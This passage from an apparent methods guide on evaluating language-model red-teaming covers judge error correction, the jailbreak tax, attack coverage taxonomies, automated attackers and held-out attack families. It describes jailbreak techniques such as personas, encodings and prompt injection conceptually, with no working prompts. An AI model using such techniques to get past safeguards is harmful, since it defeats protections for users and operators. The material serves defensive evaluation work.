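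When the observed success rate is low, the correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate. If the false-positive rate were 3.5%, the observed 5% would become 2.1%. In FAR.AI's chemical domain, the false-positive rate was 7.6%, so an observed 5% there would be compatible with no successful attacks.

The correction applies to single replies, but best-of-many counting makes false positives much worse. Suppose every attack on the pharmacy fails and the judge's mistakes are independent. With five tries per goal, a 2.3% false-positive rate would wrongly mark 11% of the goals as broken. With all 19 techniques, or 95 tries per goal, it would mark 89%. The team can avoid this by having a person read every apparent success. In 5,700 runs there would be about 131 false alarms, which would take a little over two hours to read at a minute each.

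Reading only the apparent successes won't reveal the ones the judge missed, so the team should also read a random sample of apparent failures. It can then estimate:

true rate = observed rate × share of apparent successes that are real + (1 − observed rate) × share of apparent failures that are really successes

If the judge flags 5% of replies as successes, 80% of those flags are correct, and 1% of the unflagged replies are missed successes, the true success rate is about 4.95%. This calculation is safer when the team has chosen its validation sample by the judge's verdict. Timm and colleagues chose 400 of their 600 replies this way, half of them apparent successes. In a test with far fewer apparent successes, the same judge would probably have a lower false-positive rate and a higher false-negative rate than the published figures.

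A judge's error rates on one attack family may be badly wrong for another. Suppose the judge can hardly read Morse code and misses 80% of successful replies written in it. If 30% of the Morse attacks work, the judge will report about 7.6%, and correcting with the old error rates will give about 7.2%, less than a quarter of the true rate. Decoding the replies before judging them would help, but the team would still need a hand-labelled sample of Morse attacks.

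The same problem affects comparisons between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's replies correctly. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each system, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend publishing the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack method.

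### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer and answer badly. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss without having to grade dangerous answers. They instructed or trained models to refuse harmless questions in mathematics and biology, used eight jailbreaks to get the answers anyway, and marked them against the known solutions. They also reworded sums to be about bombs, so that a model's own safeguards refused them, and used a matching set about unicorns to check that odd subject matter alone didn't confuse the model. The tax is:

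tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's normal accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak, leaving out refusals. If a model normally gets 90% of questions right, and after a jailbreak is right on only 18% of the questions it answers, the tax is 80%. Attacks that use another model to rewrite the prompt, such as PAIR and TAP, had the highest tax, up to 92% in mathematics. Giving the model a long series of example answers barely reduced accuracy.

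The tax had no clear relation to the success rate, so an attack that succeeds more often may be less useful to the attacker. Suppose one attack gets answers to 90% of questions with the 80% tax just described, and another gets answers to 40% with no tax. The first gets correct answers to about 16% of the questions and the second to 36%.

Studies disagree about whether stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found a similar loss across sizes for most attacks. In May 2026 Zhu and colleagues, at Anthropic, tested five Claude models and found that the strongest lost far less accuracy than the weakest.

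Both results can be right, because the attacks differed. Zhu and colleagues used fixed templates and ciphers, so their test left out the model-written prompts that had the highest tax in 2025. Much of the loss in their weaker models came from failing to decode the ciphers, which stronger models can largely do. It is less clear that a stronger model could recover a question that the attacker's rewriting has garbled. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting models to keep the core of the question intact, but the models may not have done so.

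The newer study is the better guide to current models, though its questions were harmless, multiple-choice and all about biology. The loss was larger on tasks that needed more reasoning, and in a preliminary test of the model as an agent, the loss averaged 40%, even with a version of the strongest model. An attacker who wants to carry out a long cyberattack may therefore still lose a substantial part of the model's ability, but one who wants the pharmacy's assistant to repeat a customer's record probably won't, since that takes almost no reasoning. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the loss when arguing that a model is safe, which seems right given how much it varies between attacks.

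### The resilience gap and the cost of an attack

*Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, defines the **resilience gap** as a model's ordinary safety score minus its score under a standard set of jailbreaks, with the same judge for both. In version 0.5 of the benchmark, the jailbreaks lowered the average score of 39 text models by 19.81 percentage points, and 35 of the models received a lower safety grade. The scores of five models that also accept images fell by an average of 25.27 points.

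The gap is the difference between a model's safety scores with and without an attack. Unlike a success rate alone, it takes into account how often the model gives unsafe answers when it isn't attacked. But a model can have a smaller gap than another and still be less safe in both conditions. For example, a model whose score falls from 95 to 75 has a gap of 20 points, while one whose score falls from 50 to 45 has a gap of only 5. Buyers therefore need both scores as well as the gap.

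If one judge scores both conditions with the same error rates, its false positives cancel, and the observed gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate). With FAR.AI's error rates, a true gap of 20 points would appear as 14.8. But the benchmark's attacks include role-play and encoding, which change how the replies look, so the judge may well make different mistakes under attack.

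FAR.AI's estimates of $58 and $278 per universal jailbreak measure the attacker's cost instead. Cost is easier to relate to a real threat because it can be compared with an attacker's budget, whether that is a thief's $100 or a state's millions. It also distinguishes an attack that needs a thousand tries from one that works at once, even if both eventually reach every goal. But if a model's price falls, the attack looks easier even when the safeguards haven't changed. The judge's errors also affect the estimate, because a judge that misses successes makes working jailbreaks seem rarer and therefore more expensive to find.

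*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* suggests plotting the share of goals reached against the number of requests, which combines much of this information in one curve. The pharmacy could plot this share after one, five, ten and fifty messages, with a second line for the plain request. Multiplying the number of messages by the price of each would show what an attacker would pay for each further goal.

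## Coverage of attack categories

A low attack success rate can mean that a model is robust or that the red team tried few kinds of attack. To tell these apart, the team also has to report its **coverage**, the share of a stated space of attacks that the test exercised:

coverage = units exercised / units in the stated space

Coverage is hard to measure mainly because someone has to decide which attacks to count in the denominator. If the pharmacy's team runs each of its 19 techniques separately, it covers 100% of its own list, but none of the 240 three-way combinations and only a small part of a list that also includes images, tools and attempts to overload the service.

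Researchers have measured coverage against the categories in a taxonomy, the variety of attacks that succeed, and the internal states that prompts produce in a model. A test can score well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The 932-paper audit

In *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (May 2026), Iyer, Jamshidi and two colleagues at the security company Palo Alto Networks built a large taxonomy of attacks on language models and used it to check what public benchmarks leave out. They started from 932 papers on such attacks, dating from 2023 to the first half of 2026. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro extract every named attack that someone could carry out while a model is in use, which excludes tampering with its training. This produced 6,366 mentions. They then merged duplicates and different names for the same attack, which left 2,521 attack groups.

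The researchers sorted these groups into a tree of 507 narrow attack types, or leaves. Of these, 401 contain at least one attack from the papers. The researchers added the other 106 from the wider security literature or by working out what an attacker might try, such as planting instructions in a calendar invitation.

They also placed every leaf in a grid of four targets by six techniques. The rows are the attacker's aims: to get harmful output, to make the model misuse its tools, to extract private information, or to make the service slow, costly or useless. The columns depend on which defence the attack gets past:

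- **Instructional** attacks upset the model's ranking of whose instructions come first.
- **Persuasion** gets around the training that makes the model refuse, and includes personas.
- **Obfuscation** gets past filters on the input, and includes most encodings.
- **Cross-modal** attacks use images, sound or video, where safety measures may be weaker than for text.
- **Indirect injection** exploits the model's trust in outside data, such as web pages.
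- **Model internals** attacks interfere with the model's computation or exploit its architecture.

The table gives the number of leaves in each cell. The letters mark the cells that three main benchmarks test: HarmBench (H), InjecAgent (I) and AgentDojo (A). The last two are for models that use tools.

| Target | Instructional | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Cross-modal | Indirect injection | Model internals |
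|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 78 (H) | 108 (H) | 125 (H) | 53 (H) | 0 | 13 |
| Misuse of tools | 9 | 4 | 2 | 8 | 45 (I, A) | 0 |
| Private information | 10 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 (I, A) | 13 |
| Service disruption | 13 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Together, HarmBench, InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. HarmBench has only a few methods in two of its cells, and excluding those cells lowers the total to 4, or 17%. InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover the same two cells, neither of which HarmBench covers. Adding three more public benchmarks, AdvBench, JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, doesn't increase the number of cells covered.

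Counting leaves instead gives a much higher figure of about 80%, because the six cells contain 409 of the 507 leaves. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure because a lack of research may be the only reason a cell has few leaves. One attack in the empty bottom row made reasoning models generate up to 46 times as many tokens while still answering correctly. A benchmark that grades only the answers would not detect this attack, although the operator would have to pay for the extra tokens.

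That is a good argument against the 80% figure, but the 25% figure is also distorted because it gives a cell with one leaf the same weight as a cell with 125. Neither figure accounts for how likely or harmful the attacks are. The grid also lists no attacks that steal private information through indirect injection, although two of the benchmarks test for them. A cell may therefore be empty because the taxonomy omits attacks that exist.

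A red team should first remove the cells for attacks that the system's attackers can't carry out. The pharmacy's customers can't alter the internal states of a rented model, so most of the last column is out of scope. Without that column, the benchmarks' coverage rises to 6 of 20 cells, or 30%, though the tests haven't changed.

The pharmacy's plan probably fills four of the 20 cells, or 20%. Its attacker goals include obtaining harmful advice and other people's records. Its personas and scripts mostly belong under persuasion, and its encodings under obfuscation. The list of empty cells is more useful than the percentage. The team has no test in which a customer hides a request in a photograph of a label, or in which someone tries to run up the pharmacy's bill.

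### Errors in the taxonomy

Gemini classified 95.2% of the attack groups by comparing their descriptions with the list of leaves, so Iyer and colleagues checked its work. In a human review of 200 classifications, 92.0% were correct, and only 2 of the 16 errors put an attack in the wrong branch of the tree. When two experts classified 115 attacks separately, they chose the same cell for 86.1% and the same leaf for 70.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 reclassified the 200 attacks and chose the same row as Gemini for 94.5%, the same cell for 80.5% and the same leaf for 63.0%.

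The rows therefore look reliable, but the leaves much less so. The 92.0% figure may also be too high, because the two experts had different standards. One accepted 92% of Gemini's classifications and the other only 72%. These doubts don't affect which cells the benchmarks fill, since the researchers placed the benchmarks by reading their documentation.

Gemini also missed nine of the 85 attacks in 13 papers that an expert checked by hand, though it invented none. All nine were lesser-known attacks, which is a problem for a coverage list because a red team is least likely to think of those without help.

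Inconsistent names make attacks hard to count. GCG, which adds gibberish to a request, appears under 29 names across 376 papers, and AutoDAN appears under 11 names across 259 papers. A team that compiled its list from papers without merging the names could test GCG repeatedly and report it as 29 different attacks.

The taxonomy also has sixty leaves that are too broad, each covering ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images that mislead a model, contains 126 attacks, so a team could mark it as covered after testing one and leave the other 125 untried.

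The papers came from a database that doesn't publish its selection criteria. As a check, Iyer and colleagues searched the references of an independent survey and found 26 attack papers that should have qualified. Their collection contained only 8 of these, but their taxonomy already included the techniques from the other 18 because papers in the collection had cited them. They call the categories "design choices, not natural kinds", and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

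They also saw only public benchmarks, not the private test suites of AI developers and red-teaming companies. Including those suites could only reduce the number of empty cells, so the result is better read as an upper bound on the gaps in coverage for red teaming as a whole, although they describe it as a lower bound.

### When a cell counts as covered

Iyer and colleagues count a cell as fully covered if a benchmark has a dedicated set of tests for it or at least five methods in it, and as partly covered if the benchmark has one to four methods in it. The attacks don't have to work. In *AUTOPI*, a paper on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count a technique as covered only if at least one attack that uses it succeeds.

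Under the success rule, coverage depends on the target as well as the test, so even the most thorough test would score 0% against a model that resisted every attack. The automated attacker AutoPI covered 31 of 34 techniques against the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B but only 9 against Claude Haiku 5.5. The Haiku test had about a tenth as many scenarios and stricter labelling, but the main reason for the gap is probably that Haiku is harder to attack. AutoPI succeeded in only 6 of the 97 Haiku scenarios.

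A red team therefore needs to report separately which techniques it tried and which succeeded, along with how hard it tried each one, because the same tick can represent very different amounts of evidence. Suppose the pharmacy's team is testing whether persona attacks can extract a stranger's prescriptions.

A single successful persona attack shows that the deployment has this weakness, and under the pharmacy's rules it stops the launch. A team that moves on after the first success won't learn how many other personas would work.

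**One failed attempt** shows almost nothing. A persona that works one time in ten will fail on its first try 90% of the time.

If a thousand independent attempts with one persona all failed, the team could rule out that persona for practical purposes, unless it rarely works. A persona that works one time in a thousand would still fail every attempt with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The team would also know very little about any other persona. Trying a thousand different personas once each would give better evidence about persona attacks in general, but worse evidence about any particular one.

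A single success shows that a cell contains a working attack, but repeated failures can't rule one out. For each cell, the team should record how many variants it ran, how often it tried each, and how many succeeded. For encoding cells, it should also record whether the model could read the encoding.

### Attackers that repeat what works

Automated attackers can succeed often with very few kinds of attack. Damianakis and Psounis compared several attackers on AgentDojo, where attacks arrive by indirect injection. They used a taxonomy with six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the text of each successful attack three times without being told which attacker had written it, and a technique counted if it was included at least twice.

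| Attacker, against Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken | Techniques that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 21 of 34 |
| AutoPI, refining one known attack | 68.2% | 20 of 34 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 22 of 34 |
| AutoPI, working through the taxonomy | 42.9% | 31 of 34 |

The Climbing the Hill attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, broke about twice as many scenarios as the taxonomy-guided version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. Over 99% of its successful attacks included a claim of authority. Training that rewards only success gives an attacker little incentive to move on from a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis report that GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated red-teamer, also converged on a narrow class of strategies when it trained against a single defender.

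Coverage matters when a developer uses successful attacks to train the next model. In one experiment cited by Damianakis and Psounis, developers added attacks clustered around two templates to a model's safety training. The success rate of an unfamiliar attack family then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

Omitting a class of attack can make a model look safer but never less safe. Let R꜀ be the share of scenarios in which the model withstands the best possible attacker who uses only class c. If a test includes only the classes in S, out of all the classes in C, then:

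min R꜀ over S ≥ min R꜀ over C

If a chatbot withstands 95% of persona attacks, 90% of encoding attacks and 40% of image attacks, a team that skips image attacks will report a worst case of 90% instead of 40%.

An attacker who is free to use every technique may still overlook the best one. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker was restricted to one technique, imitating the structure of a conversation.

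AutoPI's advantage in coverage is smaller than it appears in the table. An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new technique, so Damianakis and Psounis also compared equal samples of 98 successes. In these samples, AutoPI covered 22.9 techniques on average, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5.

Writing attacks from a taxonomy and then scoring them with the same taxonomy is also somewhat circular, so Damianakis and Psounis measured how much the attacks differed in meaning without using the taxonomy. Over all scenarios, PIMiner's attacks were at least as varied as AutoPI's. AutoPI's were clearly more varied only in scenarios that a standard attack had failed to break. The broader point about repetition is better supported, since Climbing the Hill came last of these three in the equal samples despite breaking the most scenarios.

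### Searching for variety

One way to prevent this collapse is to give the attacker a grid to fill. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method for jailbreaks, looks for an attack in every combination of risk category and attack style. AutoPI similarly works through its taxonomy, writing one attack for each of the 132 sub-techniques. It can try a known attack first. It rewrites each failed attack up to three times, using a judge's explanation of what went wrong and keeping to the same sub-technique. This allows at most 529 attempts per scenario (1 + 132 + 132 × 3).

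A grid makes gaps easy to see, but the search can only be as broad as the list behind it. Other methods use no list and reward the attacker for text that differs from its earlier attempts. Attackers learn to exploit this by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant openings, which change the text but not the attack. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google DeepMind rewards the red-teaming system it uses on Gemini 4 for new manipulation techniques rather than new wordings.

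A third approach makes coverage a condition that the whole set of attacks must meet. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, define it as:

C(A) = (1/k) × Σ I(max Vⱼ(p) > τⱼ)

Here A is the set of attack prompts and k is the number of threat categories. Vⱼ(p) is a score for how badly the model failed in category j when given prompt p, and τⱼ is the threshold above which a score counts as a failure. The indicator I is 1 if the highest score in category j exceeds τⱼ and 0 otherwise, so further failures in the same category don't increase coverage. A separate condition requires the prompts to differ from one another.

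On OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, this search found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities across all six categories, compared with 12 for human experts given the same number of queries. The categories are types of failure, such as data theft and misuse of tools, so covering all six doesn't show that the search used many kinds of attack. This is why the separate condition on variety matters. Requiring full coverage also assumes that the model has a weakness in every category. If any category has none, no set of prompts can meet the coverage condition.

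A search that finds a wider variety of attacks usually succeeds less often. Damianakis and Psounis cite results from another system, ASPIRE, in which a search that only refined promising attacks succeeded 45.5% of the time and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while a search that only explored succeeded 40.0% of the time and found 81. A team should favour refinement if it wants to know how easily an attacker can get in, and exploration if it wants a list of weaknesses to repair.

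### Coverage inside the model

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests run. Researchers adapted this idea to small neural networks by counting how many neurons a set of inputs activates. This measure works badly for testing the safety of language models, because harmless text also activates neurons.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, proposed in February to measure only the parts of the model's internal state that relate to harmful content. They give the model 100 harmful prompts, called the calibration set, and record its internal states in four middle layers. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these states vary most. The score of a new prompt x on direction j is:

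fⱼ(x) = vⱼᵀ(h(x) − μ₀)

Here h(x) is the model's internal state when it reads the prompt, μ₀ is the average state for the calibration set, and vⱼ is the direction. The simplest of RACC's six measures is the share of the 64 directions on which at least one test prompt scores above a threshold. A second counts the directions that are among the strongest for some prompt, and a third counts the levels of intensity the prompts reach. The remaining three cover combinations: which pairs of directions are active together, which clusters of calibration prompts the test reaches, and which clusters have a test prompt far from their centre.

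To test RACC, Wei, Zhang and colleagues started with a set of plain harmful prompts and added more prompts of various kinds. A good measure should barely respond to rewordings and harmless prompts, and should rise most for successful jailbreaks. These are the average changes in coverage on three small open-weight models, with prompts from two public sets:

| Prompts added | RACC, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, SorryBench | Neurons, ORBench |
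|---|---|---|---|---|
| More plain harmful prompts | +5.82% | +11.02% | +8.75% | +7.90% |
| Rewordings of existing prompts | +1.74% | +6.74% | +7.77% | +21.65% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.76% | +2.68% | +21.56% | +43.26% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.67% | +17.89% | +9.60% | +12.89% |

Neuron coverage rose most when the researchers added harmless prompts, so a team could raise its score by padding the test with them. Harmless prompts hardly changed RACC, so it could help a team choose from a large set of candidate prompts, many of them useless.

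The results are less convincing as evidence that RACC measures coverage of attacks. On SorryBench, successful jailbreaks raised the score only slightly more than extra plain prompts did, and on one of the three models, Vicuna, the two increases were practically equal (7.63% and 7.62%). This is probably because the researchers chose the calibration prompts to cover harmful topics. When they looked at what the directions represented, they found subjects such as deception, violence and self-harm. With the test kept at 100 prompts, increasing the number of harm categories from two to ten raised RACC's average score by 52%. RACC seems to be a good measure of how many subjects a test covers, but a team could score well without trying any personas or encodings.

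A full score on one of the measures can also mean very little. On Qwen2.5 7B, the plain harmful prompts alone exceeded the threshold on at least 99% of the directions, so adding attacks could barely raise the score. On Llama 2, the plain prompts exceeded it on only about half.

RACC needs the model's internal states, so the pharmacy would have to ask the model's developer to run the measurement, or run it itself on an open-weight model and hope the result carries over. Wei, Zhang and colleagues tested models with up to 13 billion parameters and left open whether the method works on much larger ones.

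### Whether attack families are real kinds

Coverage by category is most informative when the attacks in a category exploit the same weakness. If all persona attacks work in the same way, tests of eight personas are good evidence about a ninth, and a fix for some should help against the rest. If they only look alike, those tests are weak evidence about any other persona, even if the category is marked as covered.

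Some research suggests that jailbreaks from different attack families share a mechanism. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues identified a single direction in models' internal states that corresponds to refusal, and several other groups have suggested that the features behind jailbreaks are universal. The experiments on role-play and on little-used languages, two quite different families, also showed a similar gap between recognising harm and refusing.

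Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested the idea of universal features directly. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 attack methods on five open-weight models. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict whether an attack will succeed from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt. For attack methods included in the training data, the main probes were right at least 70% of the time on every model, and over 80% on three.

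The researchers then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from training, one at a time. The probes' average accuracy on the withheld method was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than random guessing. They did consistently better only on Ministral, a model without safety fine-tuning. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit distinct features.

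This weakens the case for attack families as well as for a universal mechanism. The researchers withheld single methods, not whole families, so some of the probes' training examples were presumably closely related to the method they failed on. But a probe's failure doesn't prove that the attacks have nothing in common, because the probe may track the right feature and put the dividing line in the wrong place for a new method. Kirch and colleagues also accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes can't detect.

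Another of their experiments partly supports a shared mechanism. They used probes trained jointly on many attack methods to push the models' internal states away from the pattern associated with successful jailbreaks. With the most effective type of probe, average compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 21.0% to 4.8%. The probes evidently captured something that affects refusal in general, but the test used plain requests, so it doesn't show that the change would stop every kind of jailbreak.

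The two sets of results are compatible if attacks interfere with refusal in many ways but all weaken the same final step. A defence at that step might then work against several families of attack at once, but a red team would still have to test each way of reaching it. This seems the most plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it on current frontier models.

The taxonomy behind AutoPI has six classes of attack, each meant to interfere with a different decision by the model, such as whose text it is reading or what form its answer should take. Damianakis and Psounis, who developed the taxonomy, also conjecture that successful attacks form separate regions, one for each technique. They treat the regions as an intuition that guided the design, not as an established fact.

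The pharmacy's red team can check whether its attack families are useful for its own assistant without settling the question for all models. It could test whether the results from seven personas predict which goals the eighth will reach better than the encoding results do. It could also repair the assistant using four of the personas and test whether the other four stop working. If they do, "persona attacks" is a useful category for that assistant; otherwise, the team should count each persona separately. It would have to repeat the check on another model, because attack success can vary widely between models. The best attack on Ministral worked over 90% of the time, while no method that Kirch and colleagues tried on Llama 3.2 3B worked more than 14% of the time.

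## How new an unknown attack can be

An attack may be new to a red team even though the team has tested all of its components. How well a clean result predicts a model's resistance to unknown attacks depends on how much those attacks differ from the ones the team ran.

Suppose the library's team has tested the retired detective and Morse code separately, and the chatbot resisted both. A month later, a reader gets the murderer's name with an attack the team never tried. That attack could be unknown in three ways.

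- **A new wording** uses a known technique in different words. The reader might ask for a retired police surgeon instead of a detective.
- **A new combination** joins known techniques that the team had tested only apart. The reader might have the detective speak in Morse code.
- **A new technique** works in a way that isn't on the team's list. If the team had never thought of images, a photograph of a handwritten question would be one.

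A team can test new wordings directly by running a sample that a program generates at random, though the result applies only to wordings the program could have produced. It can also test new combinations directly, by sampling them from its list or covering every pair. It has no way to sample new techniques, so the evidence there is indirect, such as how often new techniques have appeared before, or how well a defence built without one known family of attacks works against that family.

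Whether an attack counts as a new technique or a new combination of known ones depends on which techniques a team has already listed. A team whose list includes metaphor and fiction could call a harmful request in verse a new combination, while a team that had listed only ciphers and personas would call it a new technique. Any claim about how new attacks are therefore depends partly on how broad the list's entries are.

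### The case for a nearly exhaustive suite

Someone who thinks a test suite could come close to exhaustive might argue as follows:

1. New jailbreaks are mostly recombinations of known skills.
2. The skills are few enough to list.
3. Results from a sample of combinations hold for the rest.

If all three premises were true, a team could list the skills, test a sample of their combinations and reasonably expect few surprises. Given the word "mostly", the test suite could not be fully exhaustive, but a nearly exhaustive one would be a great improvement on current practice.

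### Rebuilding later jailbreaks from earlier skills

In *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested the first premise on 32 jailbreak papers from November 2022 to November 2024. They used an automated pipeline to extract 16,901 skills, such as making a request look like academic work, from the attacks. They compressed the skills from attacks before 15 August 2024 into a dictionary of about 397 basic skills, which they call primitives. They then tried to rebuild the skills in later attacks as weighted mixtures of a few primitives.

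According to the project page for *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, five to seven primitives were enough on average to rebuild a later skill. As the dictionary was built from more attacks, its score for explaining later skills rose and then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, apparently out of 5. The researchers take this as a sign of diminishing novelty.

The result is good evidence that later jailbreaks resembled earlier ones, but much weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted them. For a single skill, there are about 80 billion ways to choose five primitives from 397 and 290 trillion ways to choose seven, and an attack can use several skills. A red team may therefore recognize the primitives in a new attack after seeing it, even if the list would not have helped them predict that combination.

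The levelling off could also mean either that attacks were becoming less novel or that the dictionary couldn't express what was new in them. The later attacks came from only about three months of papers, too short a period to show much about techniques that take years to discover. The scores would be easier to interpret alongside scores for skills invented to be unlike any jailbreak. If the dictionary rebuilt those skills equally well, its entries would be too general to test the premise.

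A training experiment in the same study comes closer to testing prediction. The researchers trained two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, on varied combinations of the primitives. The models then gave fewer harmful answers to unseen jailbreaks, including multi-turn ones, without a sharp rise in needless refusals. Training on the old primitives evidently helped against later attacks, even if nobody could have named those attacks beforehand, but it did not stop all of them.

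A red team could test prediction more strictly by freezing its list and its attack generator on a fixed date. As new jailbreaks appeared, the team would check whether the generator had already produced an attack that worked the same way, and how many attempts that took.

### How often new attacks appear

The May 2026 audit of 932 papers seems to support the opposite conclusion. Iyer and colleagues had Gemini record whether each paper presented an attack as its own contribution or cited it from earlier work. They conclude that about one-fifth of newly reported attacks "genuinely extend the taxonomy". The table omits the first half of 2023, which had only three papers, and its last column is calculated from the other columns.

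| Period | Papers | Mentions of attacks | New attacks claimed | Share of mentions | New attacks per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2023 | 42 | 253 | 68 | 26.9% | 1.6 |
| January–June 2024 | 74 | 528 | 101 | 19.1% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2024 | 120 | 969 | 142 | 14.7% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 183 | 1,397 | 235 | 16.8% | 1.3 |
| July–December 2025 | 182 | 1,446 | 259 | 17.9% | 1.4 |
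| January–10 April 2026 | 259 | 1,752 | 357 | 20.4% | 1.4 |

The one-fifth figure is a share of all mentions, so a famous old attack such as GCG is counted again in every paper that mentions it. A paper that introduces one attack and compares it with four old ones contributes one new mention out of five, however inventive the new attack is. Counting each distinct attack once gives a much higher share. Of the 2,521 attack groups, 1,133 (45%) still counted as new after the researchers' checks.

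Researchers have a reason to call their attacks new, and those checks let Iyer and colleagues catch a false claim only if it looked suspicious or another paper contradicted it. They corrected 33 such claims. Gemini may have undercounted new attacks, because it tended to miss lesser-known ones. Iyer and colleagues doubt that this undercounting fully explains the fall after 2023, because the share has risen again since late 2024 and papers describe their own attacks prominently.

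A new attack also isn't necessarily a new type of attack. Only 161 of the groups did not fit one of the taxonomy's 507 leaves. Of these, 41 were described as new, and a manual review found no type among them that was missing from the taxonomy. This puts the rate of new types at zero, which is no more trustworthy than a fifth, because the researchers designed the taxonomy around the same literature and some of its leaves are very broad. For example, the leaf for altered images contains 40 attacks described as new.

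The audit is compatible with the recombination hypothesis, since an attack can be new enough to publish and still be a mixture of old skills. The last column of the table is probably the most useful for a red team. Researchers have kept introducing 1.2 to 1.6 attacks per paper while the number of papers has grown about sixfold. Even if all of those attacks are recombinations, a test suite will fall behind unless someone updates it.

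### Listing the skills and sampling their combinations

Testing each of the 397 primitives on its own against the pharmacy's 60 goals, with five repeats, would take 119,100 runs, which is feasible for a large developer but not for the pharmacy. Testing all 78,606 pairs the same way would take about 23.6 million runs.

However, the length of the list depends on how finely its makers divide attacks. FAR.AI listed 67 techniques, the taxonomy behind AutoPI has 132 sub-techniques, and the literature audit has 507 leaves. Broad entries make the first two premises easier to satisfy, because the list is shorter and almost any new attack fits it. They also weaken the third, because one example of a broad entry is weaker evidence about the others.

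Random sampling gives a fair estimate of the average success rate across a list, but attackers look for the best attack. The variants that FAR.AI's expert chose worked on Grok 4.5 far more often than random ones did, so the success rate in a random sample can be low even when a skilled person would quickly find attacks that work.

The sample is even less reliable if it leaves out a whole kind of attack. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested several safeguards with two automated attackers. One used a genetic search, which repeatedly alters prompts and keeps the most promising, and tried a median of 720 candidates per goal. The other used a language model to guide the search and tried a median of 24. A separate guard let through 3% of the genetic attacker's attempts but about 19% of the language-model attacker's, even though the latter tried far fewer candidates. A prompt that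 primed the target model to refuse showed the opposite pattern, letting through 75% of the genetic attacker's attempts and 7% of the language-model attacker's.

A team that used only the genetic search would have kept the guard and perhaps dropped the prompt. The two attackers also tended to succeed on different goals. The correlation between their successes was 0.066 for the guard and between 0.114 and 0.213 for the other safeguards, where 1 would mean that they succeeded on exactly the same goals. These correlations are low partly because the success rates differed greatly. Still, the third premise looks the weakest of the three.

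### Leaving out a family

A team can't test an attack that nobody has described, but it can pretend not to know about one that somebody has. The attacks it sets aside are a **held-out family**. The pharmacy's team could do this with encodings, to see how well a new filter copes with the unfamiliar:

1. Remove every encoding attack from the material used to build the filter, including attacks that combine an encoding with a persona or script.
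2. Build the filter on the remaining attacks and fix its settings.
3. Run the encoding attacks, along with harmless requests in the same encodings.
4. Build a second filter with some encodings included, and test it on the same attacks, none of which it has seen.
5. Compare the two filters, then repeat the process with personas held out, and again with multi-turn scripts.

The result is the drop in performance:

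drop = detection rate with the family included − detection rate with the family left out

If the second filter catches 95% of the encoding attacks and the first catches 60%, the drop is 35 percentage points. The harmless requests matter too, because *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that some developers may train systems to recognise the features of a jailbreak and reject even harmless prompts that have them.

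Harmless examples can also leak information. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on AI agents, leaves out harmless sessions from the same computers as the held-out attacks, because a detector might otherwise learn to recognise the computer.

The same method can test a suite instead of a defence. The team would first run only personas and scripts and list the goals they reach. It would then run encodings and count how many of the goals they reach are already on the list. If few are, the smaller suite would have given the team little warning of the encoding attacks.

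Held-out testing of this kind has its roots in research on image classifiers. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained classifiers on images altered by one type of attack and tested them on six others, including simulated fog and snow. Their score for an attack A compares the classifier with others that had trained on A:

UAR(A) = 100 × Σ accuracy of the tested classifier / Σ best accuracy after training on A

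Both sums run over six strengths of the attack. A score of 100 means the classifier did as well as if it had trained on A. The table gives results for classifiers trained on an attack that changes each pixel by up to a set amount.

| Strength of attack in training | Score on the same attack | Average score on six held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
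| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

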